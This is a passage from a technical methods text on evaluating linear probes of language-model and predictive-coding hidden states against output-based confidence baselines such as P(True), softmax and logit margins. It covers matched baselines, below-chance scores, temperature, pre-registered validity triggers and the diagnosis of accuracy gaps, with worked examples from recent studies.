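| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Length normalisation made the ranking worse here because it lifted "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) did best among the output scores, although it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same value.

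The probe beat the best output score, which was always P(True), for every combination of model and question type. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative gaps, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. For Llama, the probe's lead over the two likelihood scores was much larger than its lead over P(True), so a study that used only likelihoods would have reported much more hidden knowledge.

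No experiment can show that the definition is fully met. One good probe is enough on the internal side, but the maximum on the other side covers every possible output score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. Their result shows that the probe beats those three, but a better output score could still shrink the gap. They also picked the best output score separately for each combination using the test questions, which slightly favors the baseline over the probe. It would be cleaner to choose the score on validation data, as they did for the probe's layer.

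They also tested selecting the most probable of the sampled answers, a comparison missing from Orgad and colleagues' experiment. With 1,000 samples per question, average accuracy was 21.2% for greedy decoding, 22.0% for a majority vote, 22.3% for the most probable answer and 23.7% for the probe's choice. Picking the most probable answer recovered 1.1 of the 2.5 points that the probe gained over greedy decoding. This comparison left out P(True), the strongest output score in the main experiment, which might have recovered more.

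The choice of score mattered even more in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto asked four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether a proposed answer to a medical exam question was correct. Each of 500 questions appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and another language model rewrote every version in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained a linear probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on all four styles of the other 100.

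| Output score | Probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average entropy of the generated tokens | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Self-consistency | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| P(True), Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 |
| P(True), Gemma-3-4B | 0.04 |
| P(True), Qwen2.5-7B | within 0.01 |
| P(True), Llama-3-8B | none |

Self-consistency is the share of three random samples that agree with the model's most probable answer. Like entropy, it measures confidence regardless of which answer the model gives, so neither score suits this task, and the probe's large leads over them are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. P(True) is a suitable baseline, and the probe has almost no lead over it on the two larger models.

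Even the leads of 0.04 and 0.05 are uncertain. Mishra and colleagues reported the probe's results at the layer that did best on the test items, and the 95% intervals around its AUROCs on textbook questions extend about 0.06 either way. The choice of layer probably mattered little, since several layers usually did about as well as the best. Mishra and colleagues still consider the probe faster because it needs only one pass through the model and no generated answer, but P(True) also needs only one pass, since it came from the first-token logits on the same prompt.

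Four models are too few to show that P(True) catches up as models grow, and the largest model in the *Inside-Out* study, Gemma-2-9B, had the widest gap. The tasks also differ. Exam questions offer a few plausible answers, whereas the factual questions required the model to rank a large set of its own guesses about obscure people and products.

### Giving the baseline the same labels

In both studies, the probe learned from labelled examples, unlike the output scores. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A probe learns from such labels what counts as correct in the task and how to weigh the evidence, so part of its lead over the output scores may come from the training rather than from the hidden states.

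To remove this advantage, the researcher should fit a second classifier to the output scores, using the same labelled items, the same training, validation and test split, and the same search over regularisation strengths as for the first. Fitting a threshold won't improve the ranking, so a higher AUROC requires combining several scores, such as sequence likelihood, number of tokens, average and largest entropy, and P(True). Such a combination is still an output score under the definition of hidden knowledge, although the *Inside-Out* study didn't include one.

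A comparison by Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, suggests how much this can matter. They tested many methods for predicting whether a model's own answers were correct. These are the Type-2 AUROCs of three of them for Llama-3-8B, on trivia questions, school mathematics and individual claims in biographies:

| Method | Uses hidden states | Learns from labels | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
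|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | yes | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| LARS | no | yes | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| P(True) | no | no | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 |

A probe's large lead over an untrained output baseline can disappear against a trained one. The probe SAPLMA beats P(True), which is untrained, by 0.123 on trivia and 0.161 on mathematics. Alone, those leads would look like strong evidence that hidden states contain information that the output lacks. But LARS, a trained score built from the output probabilities, beats SAPLMA by 0.011 and 0.019. With 1,000 questions in each set, these differences are too small to show that LARS is better than the probe. LARS also learns from the tokens of the answer, so its success could partly reflect wording.

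P(True) wasn't the best untrained score here either. SAR, which samples several answers and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for meaning, reached 0.804 on trivia and 0.768 on mathematics. One possible reason is that the *Inside-Out* study ranked many answers to the same question, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues ranked answers to different questions. No output score is best on every task, so the strongest baseline in one study may be mediocre in another.

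A matched comparison also requires deciding how much of the output to include. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of linear probe to hidden states and to logits. They gave vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked, for instance, whether there was a blue sphere. The probes then predicted facts about the scene, including some not mentioned in the question. The table gives their results for LLaVA-7B. The first three columns show accuracy for the object asked about, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects.

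| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Two logits ("Yes" and "No") | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| About 30 logits | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| About 170 logits | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| About 500 logits | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two answer logits contain almost no information about the object's colour, but a few hundred logits contain as much as the hidden state does. The hidden state is clearly more informative only about the other objects. If the researcher had compared the hidden state with the two answer logits alone, the hidden state would have appeared to contain a lot of information that the output lacks.

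The logits are a linear function of the normalised final hidden state. A model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than that state has components, so the full list of logits normally determines the state. A probe on the state therefore can't find information that is missing from the full list of logits.

The number of logits in the baseline should therefore depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model's answer fails to reflect what it has computed, the baseline should use the outputs that determine or evaluate the answer. If the claim is that recovering a fact requires access to the activations, the baseline should include every logit that an outsider can see. Many commercial services reveal only the top 20. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated that restriction, accuracy on colour for LLaVA-7B fell to at most 0.56, still far above chance. A baseline with more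 logits also has more weights to fit, so it can overfit when there are few labels, as a probe can.

### When a baseline scores below chance

A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 carries some information but ranks items backwards. Almost any probe looks good beside such a baseline, so the researcher should find out what caused the low value before continuing.

In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) detect false answers from hidden states throughout a model's layers. Their system's AUROC exceeds 98% on two question-answering data sets, HaluEval and TriviaQA, with two 7-billion-parameter models. On the same data sets and models, three output scores (P(True), average token probability and average token entropy) have AUROCs between 41.1% and 49.7%. Alvi and colleagues take these low AUROCs as confirmation that output confidence is severely miscalibrated. But poor calibration alone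 can't explain them, because a badly calibrated score can still rank answers perfectly.

If a test had 500 true and 500 false answers, an uninformative score would land within about 3.6 points of 50% in 95% of samples. A result of 49.7% is therefore indistinguishable from chance, but 41.1% is too low for chance to explain.

The next thing to check is the sign of each score, because it's easy to reverse one in code. High probability should predict a true answer and high entropy a false one. Correcting a reversal here would only raise 41.1% to 58.9%, still far below the probes. It's unlikely that all the labels were swapped, because another output score in the same comparison, which concentrates on key tokens, reached between 70.5% and 80.6%.

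Errors can also come from reading the wrong tokens. "True", "true" and "True" with a leading space may be three different tokens, and P(True) is nearly meaningless if the code reads one that the model would never produce. An average over tokens should include only the answer's tokens, because the values for the question's tokens are unrelated to whether the answer is true.

Length can push a score below chance even when the code is correct. In the TriviaQA test, the true answers were the data set's reference answers and the false ones came from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The two scored models wrote none of these answers, so average probability measured how predictable each text was rather than a model's confidence in its own answer. A true answer might be a single surprising name with probability 0.3. A false answer might begin with a token of probability 0.1 and continue with four at 0.9,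 for a length-normalised likelihood of 0.58. With enough pairs like this, the score would rank false answers above true ones.

The twelve results may not come from these answers. An earlier paper, *HD-NDEs* (2025), contains the same twelve values to the decimal, but it used different test items: 1,000 examples from each data set, with, for each question, the true and false answers whose text differed most. Separate runs on different items are unlikely to agree so exactly, so Alvi and colleagues most likely reused published results, which is common practice. If so, the 98% and the 41% to 50% were measured on different test items, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give a discrimination gap.

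The low values on HaluEval and TriviaQA in *HD-NDEs* could be due to answer length, because choosing the most different answers favours pairs of unequal length. When true and false statements in the same paper differed by only a few words, average probability scored above 50% in 23 of 24 combinations of model and topic. But choosing pairs by difference gave between 53.1% and 56.4% on Natural Questions, so it doesn't always lead to low values. Recomputing the AUROC among answers of equal length would test the explanation.

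If a score ranks items backwards, the researcher can learn this from the training data and reverse the score. Reversing it after seeing the test result would use the test labels. A classifier fitted to the output scores learns the direction along with the weights, which is another reason to use one.

### Changing the temperature

Temperature is one more setting that affects the strength of a softmax baseline. The researcher divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax:

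$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the answers to each question stays the same, so the network's choice and accuracy don't change. With two possible answers, the ranking of questions by confidence doesn't change either, because dividing every margin by the same number preserves their order.

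With three or more answers, the ranking of questions can change. Take one question with logits (2, 0, 0) and another with (2, 1, −5):

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability at $T=1$ | At $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| (2, 1, −5) | 0.73 | 0.42 |

At $T=1$, the network is less confident on the second question than on the first because its top answer there has a close rival, and the third answer has little effect. At $T=10$, the close rival matters less, and the third answer's very low logit leaves more probability for the top answer. This reverses the two questions' confidence ranking, which can change AUROC.

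Cacioli tested the effect on ten of the energy-based image classifiers, all trained with cross-entropy, using the top-two margin as the softmax baseline. Classifiers trained with squared error produced logits about 15 times smaller, so Cacioli divided the cross-entropy logits by a temperature of about 15 to match. Rescaling lowered the Type-2 AUROC of softmax from 0.841 to 0.789. The energy probe stayed at 0.761, so its deficit shrank from 0.080 to 0.027. Cacioli added this test after the planned analysis and suggests that rescaled softmax may be the fairer baseline for networks trained with cross-entropy.

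That suggestion is unsuitable for testing whether a readout adds anything to the output. The rescaling gave the probe no new information and only made the softmax baseline worse. Cacioli chose the temperature to match the size of the logits, without considering how well the resulting score detected errors. In a sweep over seven temperatures from 1 to 30, softmax did best at $T=1$ and got worse at every step, falling to 0.784 at $T=30$. Anyone using the original network already has the 0.841 baseline, and a readout that can't beat it has no demonstrated advantage.

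Logit size is also a doubtful explanation. The classifiers trained with squared error had equally small logits, yet their softmax scores still ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.836.

What happens at high temperatures suggests a different reading. With ten classes and a large $T$, the top-two margin is approximately

$$p_{(1)}(T) - p_{(2)}(T) \approx \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{10\,T}$$

so it ranks images by the difference between their two largest logits. At $T=1$ the margin also depends on how much probability goes to the other eight classes, and a high temperature removes most of that influence. The fall from 0.841 to 0.784 suggests that the other classes were helping to detect errors.

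The difference between the two largest logits is also the log-softmax margin, which the energy probe should resemble according to Cacioli's derivation. The AUROC of this difference should be close to the 0.784 that rescaled softmax reaches at $T=30$, which is only about 0.02 above the probe. Rescaled softmax is therefore a sensible reference for testing whether the probe behaves as the derivation predicts, but a test of whether the probe adds information should use the best score that can be computed from the output.

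A researcher can tune the baseline's softmax temperature on validation data, using a range that includes 1 and some lower values. The best temperature is the one with the highest validation AUROC if the study compares AUROCs, or the lowest validation log loss if it compares predicted probabilities.

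## Setting validity triggers before the experiment

A probe can beat a softmax baseline because the probe is good or because the baseline is bad, and the discrimination gap doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), for example, a probe for sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.11 in AUROC. It beat a fitted entropy score by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A training method can also weaken a score that is normally a strong baseline.

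A validity trigger is a threshold, set before the experiment, that marks the softmax baseline as unfit for the planned comparison if a result crosses it. Cacioli's April 2026 ten-seed study of the energy probe used two. They are a useful example because neither fired, yet they would have allowed the baseline to degrade by more than the probe's reported advantage.

### Why the threshold comes first

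Once the results are in, a researcher can usually argue either that a weak baseline undermines the comparison or that it doesn't matter. Suppose a probe beats the softmax baseline by 0.008 AUROC on a network whose softmax AUROC is 0.018 lower than normal. Someone who likes the result can call the 0.018 drop ordinary noise, and a critic can call it more than twice the size of the win. Both descriptions are reasonable, so people tend to choose the one that supports the conclusion they want. Setting a threshold for an acceptable baseline before the experiment removes that choice.

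Pre-registration means depositing the hypotheses and the analysis plan in a dated archive before seeing the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that high costs discourage people from trying one specification after another, so cheap experiments need some other restraint. It was answering an objection from Horton and colleagues, who saw little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Probe studies are often cheap. Cacioli estimated that reproducing all the experiments in the earlier, single-seed study of the energy probe would take about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

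Machine learning already has a lighter version of this practice. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a template by Hofman and colleagues that fixes the research question, variables, data, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set. A validity trigger also fixes how well the baseline has to perform.

The benefits of pre-registration apply only to the hypothesis that the plan covers. Cacioli had pre-registered an earlier project on the hypothesis that a predictive coding network's gradual settling would carry information about whether its answer was right. The first experiments showed that these networks barely settle, so the project moved on to the energy probe. Cacioli acknowledged that the formal benefits of the old registration did not extend to the new question. The ten-seed study had its own plan.

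### Three training conditions

The argument that the energy probe should resemble softmax assumes a network trained with cross-entropy. The ten-seed study asked what happens without it. Cacioli trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 photographs, all with the same backbone of 2.1 million parameters:

- a standard predictive coding network with cross-entropy at the output
- the same network with squared error in place of cross-entropy
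- a bidirectional network, a design from *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) that combines recognising inputs and generating them under a single energy function, and which here also used squared error

Each condition used the same ten random seeds, which allowed paired comparisons. These are the average Type-2 AUROCs:

| Training | Softmax | Energy probe | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
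| Standard, cross-entropy | 0.842 | 0.760 | −0.082 |
| Standard, squared error | 0.836 | 0.799 | −0.037 |
| Bidirectional | 0.824 | 0.832 | +0.008 |

Cacioli first reports the replication, in which the probe again trailed softmax on the standard network (p < 0.000001). This result also tests the code, since a surprising win elsewhere would be hard to trust if the known deficit had not appeared. On the bidirectional network, the probe beat softmax on all ten seeds (p = 0.000027). That network both drops cross-entropy and changes the standard design. The squared-error network, reported last, separates these two changes because it drops cross-entropy but keeps the standard design.

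Dropping cross-entropy reduced the probe's deficit by 0.045, and switching to the bidirectional design moved the gap by another 0.045. With squared error alone, the probe still trailed softmax by 0.037, so the table doesn't support Cacioli's conclusion that removing cross-entropy lets the probe match or exceed softmax whichever replacement is used.

The agreement among the ten seeds shows that the bidirectional advantage wasn't a lucky training run, but it doesn't show whether the baseline is sound. If bidirectional training weakens the softmax baseline, it will probably do so on every seed, and the p-value will be just as small.

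### The failed manipulation check

A manipulation check tests whether an experimental change had the effect that the experiment needs. Cacioli wanted the bidirectional network's internal values to move substantially during settling, because the derivation assumes that they hardly move. The plan required at least ten times as much movement as in the standard network, but the measured ratio was about 1.6.

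In Cacioli's single-seed study, the average movement per element in the standard network was between 0.00016 and 0.0021, depending on the layer. Even 1.6 times as much is almost no movement, so the experiment did not test whether a network that really settles would give the probe an advantage. Cacioli goes slightly further, saying that bidirectional dynamics are not the mechanism at this scale. That is plausible given how little the values moved, but the study doesn't isolate an explanation for the second 0.045.

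Passing the check wouldn't have shown that the movement helps either, because the ratio measures only how much the values move. In the single-seed study, adding moderate noise while the probe ran raised the largest layer average from 0.0034 to 0.056, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.736. A better plan would pair the ratio with a test of whether the movement differs between right and wrong answers.

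### What the two triggers detect

The accuracy trigger fires if the probe's accuracy on the bidirectional network exceeds softmax accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.15 points.

The confidence trigger fires if the Type-2 AUROC of softmax on the standard network exceeds that on the bidirectional network by more than 0.05. The observed difference was 0.018.

The accuracy trigger detects an output that classifies poorly. A network trained to generate images as well as recognise them might often choose the wrong class, even though its energy still indicated the right one. We would learn little about softmax in general from beating such an output. The confidence trigger detects damage that accuracy doesn't show. If a training method pushed confidence towards the same value on every image, the network could still choose the right classes while its Type-2 AUROC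 fell towards 0.5.

PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews research plans before the results exist, asks for quality checks to be "outcome-neutral". Researchers must choose them without knowing the results, and the checks must be independent of the main hypotheses. One of its examples is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had missed life there, their failure to find it elsewhere would have meant very little.

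The confidence trigger meets this standard because it uses only softmax scores. The accuracy trigger does not, because it includes the probe's performance. A probe that found better answers would set it off just as a broken output would. When the accuracy trigger fires, the researcher knows that the two readouts give different answers but not why. Comparing softmax accuracy on the bidirectional network with softmax accuracy on the standard one would test the output itself.

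### How much the tolerances let through

Let $S_0$ be the AUROC of softmax on the standard network, $S_1$ its AUROC on the bidirectional network, and $P_1$ the probe's AUROC on the bidirectional network. Then

$$P_1 - S_0 = (P_1 - S_1) - (S_0 - S_1) = 0.008 - 0.018 = -0.010$$

The probe on the bidirectional network beats that network's softmax score by 0.008 AUROC but trails the standard network's softmax score by 0.010. On the standard network, the probe trailed softmax by 0.082. Most of the change came from the probe, whose AUROC rose by 0.072, but the probe would still be behind if softmax's AUROC had not fallen by 0.018.

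This comparison is between two networks that make different errors, so it can't show that the probe adds nothing to softmax on the bidirectional network. It is relevant to the broader claim that reading the energy gives a better confidence score than softmax can. Someone who wants good confidence scores on these photographs can train the standard network and use its softmax output.

A tolerance of 0.05 is about six times the reported advantage of 0.008. Softmax on the bidirectional network could have dropped to 0.792 without setting off the trigger. A probe scoring 0.800 would then have had the same 0.008 advantage, despite scoring 0.042 below softmax on the standard network. The tolerance might suit a test for an advantage of 0.1, but it is far too wide for one this small.

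Drug regulators face a similar problem when a trial must show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. The European Medicines Agency requires a clinical and statistical justification of the margin (how much worse is acceptable), tailored to each case. For a probe study, the practical part of the justification is the smallest effect of interest, $\delta$, which is the smallest advantage that would make the probe worth using or change what we believe about the network.

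A simple rule is to allow the baseline to weaken by at most $\delta/2$. An advantage of $\delta$ or more then keeps at least half its size if we subtract the baseline's entire loss. Under this rule, no choice of $\delta$ makes Cacioli's result a meaningful win over a sound baseline. The advantage of 0.008 is meaningful only if $\delta$ is at most 0.008, which limits the tolerance to 0.004, but the baseline weakened by 0.018.

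The accuracy tolerance needs the same treatment, because each readout's Type-2 AUROC depends on its own errors. Take a readout with the accuracy and AUROC of softmax on the standard network, 78.5% and 0.842. Suppose that it got another 5% of the images wrong, chosen at random from those it had classified correctly, with no change in confidence. The old errors would still rank below the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.842, but the new ones would rank at chance:

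$$\frac{21.5 \times 0.842 + 5 \times 0.5}{26.5} \approx 0.777$$

An accuracy difference just inside the 5-point tolerance could therefore change the AUROC by 0.065, eight times the reported advantage. Keeping the change below 0.01 would require an accuracy difference under about 0.65 points. Real errors usually fall on doubtful images and distort the comparison less, so pilot data should replace this rough figure where available.

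### Allowing for noise

A narrow tolerance is useful only if the experiment can measure differences that small. Comparing two readouts on the same network is fairly precise, because the images and the quirks of training are the same for both. If the p-value for the bidirectional network came from a paired t-test, the standard error of the 0.008 advantage was about 0.001.

Comparing softmax between two training conditions is noisier. In the single-seed study, Cacioli used the difference in softmax AUROC between two training methods at the end of training, 0.018, as a rough proxy for noise. If such differences have a standard deviation of 0.018 across seeds, ten seeds give a 95% interval of about ±0.013. The interval around the observed loss of 0.018 would then run from 0.005 to 0.031. That whole range is below a tolerance of 0.05 and above one of 0.004, but a tolerance of 0.01 falls within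 it.

The check therefore needs three outcomes. It passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and is otherwise undetermined. An undetermined check should not count as a pass, because small, noisy experiments would then be the least likely to fail.

The tolerance determines how many seeds are needed. With the same rough noise estimate, and even if the true difference is zero, fitting an interval inside ±0.01 takes at least 15 seeds, and fitting it inside ±0.004 takes about 80. A 25-epoch run of the standard network took about 18 minutes in the single-seed study, so 80 runs would take about a day. Retraining a large language model 80 times is impractical, so researchers should choose a larger $\delta$ or make a narrower claim.

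### Checking both directions and setting a floor

Cacioli's accuracy trigger applies only to the bidirectional network and fires only when the probe is too accurate. On the standard network, the probe was 9.3 points less accurate than softmax, a difference almost twice the trigger's tolerance. This matters because the gap of −0.082 on that network is the reference point for the other two results, and some of that gap may come from the probe choosing different answers rather than from worse confidence in the answers it chose.

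A two-sided check on every network would have caught this. The single-seed study had already shown a similar deficit, so the plan could have included a second analysis for readouts with unequal accuracy.

The confidence check should also work in both directions. If a new training method strengthens softmax but leaves the probe unchanged, the discrimination gap will become more negative, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the probe got worse.

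Comparisons between conditions can't detect a fault that affects all of them. In the single-seed study, softmax's AUROC on the standard network rose from 0.802 after five epochs of training to 0.871 after 25. If a researcher stopped every network after five epochs, the softmax scores might agree well but all be about 0.07 too low. A floor guards against this by requiring softmax to reach a minimum accuracy and AUROC on a familiar network before any comparison begins.

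The floor should come from several pilot seeds with the same training length and test procedure as the main experiment. The ten-seed baseline would have failed a floor of 0.86 based on the single run that reached 0.871, even though the baseline may have been sound.

### Testing the checks

A check can itself be faulty, so it needs testing on cases with known answers. The compression paper that describes Hofman's template also describes an automatic gate intended to check numerical claims. The gate was never connected, and its detector found no claims in the paper's own manuscript, so it would have passed almost anything.

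Simulation can expose the same weakness in a statistical rule. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a screen that classifies language models' confidence reports as Valid, Indeterminate or Invalid. An earlier version rated a model's confidence Valid whenever it triggered no warning. In simulations, a model that expressed confidence in a random 80% of its answers passed about half the time. The corrected version also requires evidence that confidence tracks correctness, and models that expressed confidence at random passed in only 2% to 4% of simulations.

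To test a validity check on a softmax baseline, a researcher can damage pilot scores, for instance by adding noise to the confidence values until their AUROC falls by $\delta$. The check should nearly always flag the damaged scores and seldom flag the undamaged ones. If it can't do both, the study needs more seeds or items.

The code should be tested in a similar way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports six known-answer checks, run on synthetic data before any analysis of real data. The code passed four. One check required a fitted curve to explain 0.999 of the variance. The curve explained 0.9978, and the paper reports this as a miss, although it would have been easy to relax the requirement afterwards. A comparable check for a probe study would generate scores with known discrimination gaps, including zero, and confirm that the analysis recovers them.

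Trials of validity triggers have to finish before the main data arrive. Cacioli decided on the amendments to the confidence screen using the same data that the screen then classified, and so calls the verdicts descriptive until the screen is tested on new data.

### Saying what happens when a check fails

Neither trigger in the ten-seed study fired, but a plan still needs to state what happens if one does. Otherwise, a researcher can report a fired trigger as a limitation near the end of the paper and leave the main claim unchanged.

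*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) sets a strict example. Before each measurement, its protocol requires archiving the thresholds, test sets, seeds, statistics and the wording of the claim that each outcome would permit. It also requires recording a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. If a criterion is missed, the study follows a failure branch written in advance, and nobody may lower a threshold or add seeds after seeing data. All three checks in the first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

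Here is a plan of this kind for the energy probe, with 0.02 as the smallest effect of interest:

| Check | Passes if | Consequence of not passing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline floor | On the standard network, softmax is at most 0.01 in AUROC and 0.65 points in accuracy below its pilot averages | Find and repair the fault, then repeat the comparison on unused test images |
| Baseline change | Softmax AUROC differs by at most 0.01 between training conditions, in either direction | Claim only that the probe beats or trails its own network's softmax, and also report it against the best softmax score from any condition |
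| Accuracy gap | Probe and softmax differ by at most 0.65 points on each network, in either direction | Investigate the cause, and base no conclusion on Type-2 AUROC until a further analysis accounts for the different errors |
| Movement | Internal values move at least ten times as far as in the standard network | Draw no conclusion about whether movement helps |

On the bidirectional network, Cacioli's result would pass the accuracy check and fail the movement check, while the baseline change would remain undetermined under the rough noise estimate above. The advantage of 0.008 is also below 0.02. Under the plan, one could claim that the probe performed about as well as the network's softmax output. On the standard network, the result would fail the accuracy check, so the deficit of −0.082 would need further analysis before being used as a measure of worse confidence. Cacioli set the original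 thresholds before seeing the data. The thresholds here were set with hindsight, so they illustrate a better plan but can't provide a fresh test of the result.

A researcher can enforce part of the plan through the order of analysis. The floor and the baseline change require only softmax scores, so the researcher can compute them first and leave the probe's scores unopened until both verdicts are recorded. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a run that started 18 seconds after the decision rules were saved in a version-controlled archive, and the run's output includes the exact version of the rules. The paper's protocol allows later changes if the researcher logs them with reasons, but an unlogged change voids the check. It also requires someone to read the raw records behind any surprising verdict before interpreting it.

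## Finding the cause of an accuracy gap

When a probe is far more accurate than a model's answers, the model may compute something that never affects its output, its answer threshold may be in the wrong place, or it may reply in a form that the scoring code can't parse. Only the first explanation calls for access to hidden states. A researcher can tell the three apart by measuring accuracy at several points between the hidden state and the written reply to see where it drops.

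Villuri and colleagues did this for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, and for two larger models from the same family.

### The verification task

The task requires a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The 1,200 prompts use 600 arguments of 8 to 16 steps. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with an altered one.

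A language model wrote the altered conclusions under fixed instructions, and an independent check covered their logic and grammar. Of the 600 conclusions, 527 turn a positive claim into a negative one or the reverse, 46 replace one thing with another from the premises, and 27 swap two things between the halves of a sentence. For example, "the application builds and the module passes its tests" might become "the module builds and the application passes its tests". To check whether the results depended on how a language model writes false sentences, the researchers generated 503 more with fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 503 too, and reversing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference.

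The probe's label AUROC was at least 0.90 on every held-out logical structure, so it had not just memorised the structures. But a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, compared with 0.962 when they were present, so many altered conclusions evidently look odd enough on their own to be recognised without any logic. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words with their roles exchanged, where the probe scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. The probe therefore detects logical validity to some extent, but its overall score of 0.964 also reflects plausibility.

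### Five measurements

The diagnosis consists of five measurements on the same items:

1. **Free-form answer.** Let the model write its reply, and count replies that contain neither permitted answer.
2. **Forced choice.** Compare the logits for YES and NO and take the larger.
3. **Margin ranking.** Compute the label AUROC of the YES-minus-NO margin.
4. **Fitted threshold.** Choose a new threshold for the margin on training items and measure accuracy on held-out items.
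5. **Probe.** Measure the accuracy and label AUROC of a probe on the same held-out items.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Logit margin, label AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Probe, label AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
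| Probe, accuracy | 89.8% | 95.0% | – |

If accuracy rises from the free-form answer to the forced choice, the problem is the format of the reply. If it rises from the forced choice to the margin with a fitted threshold, the problem is probably the threshold used in the forced choice. Any remaining difference between that fitted margin and the probe comes from how well each separates valid from invalid conclusions.

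At 0.6B, the forced choice doesn't help, but the fitted threshold adds 31 points. At 4B, neither step changes much. At 8B, the forced choice adds 9.5 points because 113 of the 1,200 free-form replies contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Of the other 1,087 replies, 93.7% were right. Anyone who looked only at free-form accuracy might conclude that the 8B model is worse at logic than the 4B model, although its margin ranks conclusions just as well.

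A forced choice is informative only if the model gives the permitted answers a reasonable share of its probability. If YES and NO together get 1%, the difference between them may have little to do with what the model would write. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) excluded conditions from statistical comparisons when the two answer words received less than 30% of the probability.

### The threshold offset

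Qwen3-0.6B's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the answer flips from YES to NO. This distance is the threshold offset. In a normal distribution, only about two values in a million fall more than 4.6 standard deviations below the average, so the absence of negative margins among the 1,200 is unsurprising.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates this problem from poor discrimination. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, sensitivity ($d'$) is the distance between the score distributions of the two classes in units of their spread, while the criterion is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. If both classes have normal distributions with equal spread, and there are equally many items in each, the AUROC determines the best accuracy that any threshold can reach:

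$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC}), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $z$ is its inverse. For the 0.6B model's margin, an AUROC of 0.887 gives a $d'$ of 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80.4%, close to the 81.0% measured with the fitted threshold. The probe's AUROC of 0.964 gives 89.8%, the same as its measured accuracy. If a fitted threshold does much worse than the formula predicts, the fitting may be faulty or the scores may be far from normal.

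Changing the prompt can shift the offset a lot. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew in either direction (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations.

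Some of this relation is built in, because the ranking and the threshold together determine forced-choice accuracy. The more informative finding is that the ranking varied less across prompts than the accuracy did. For the 4B model, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points to 2.2 after the researchers fitted a threshold for each prompt.

### Moving the threshold

The correction for the 0.6B model has one parameter, the threshold. The researchers fitted it with one logical structure held out at a time, as they had for the probe. The fitted value, 2.93, varied by only about 0.02 between rounds, so the same constant worked for every structure.

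Fitting the threshold doesn't require labels if the share of valid conclusions is known. Half were valid here, so placing the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy. This shortcut fails when the assumed share is wrong. If only 20% of the conclusions were valid, a median threshold would give a YES to half of them, and at least 30% of the answers would be wrong.

Another label-free method estimates the model's bias toward YES from prompts that replace the content with a placeholder such as "N/A". It raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and the estimated offset differed by two standard deviations between placeholders. The bias seems to depend on the prompt containing a real argument.

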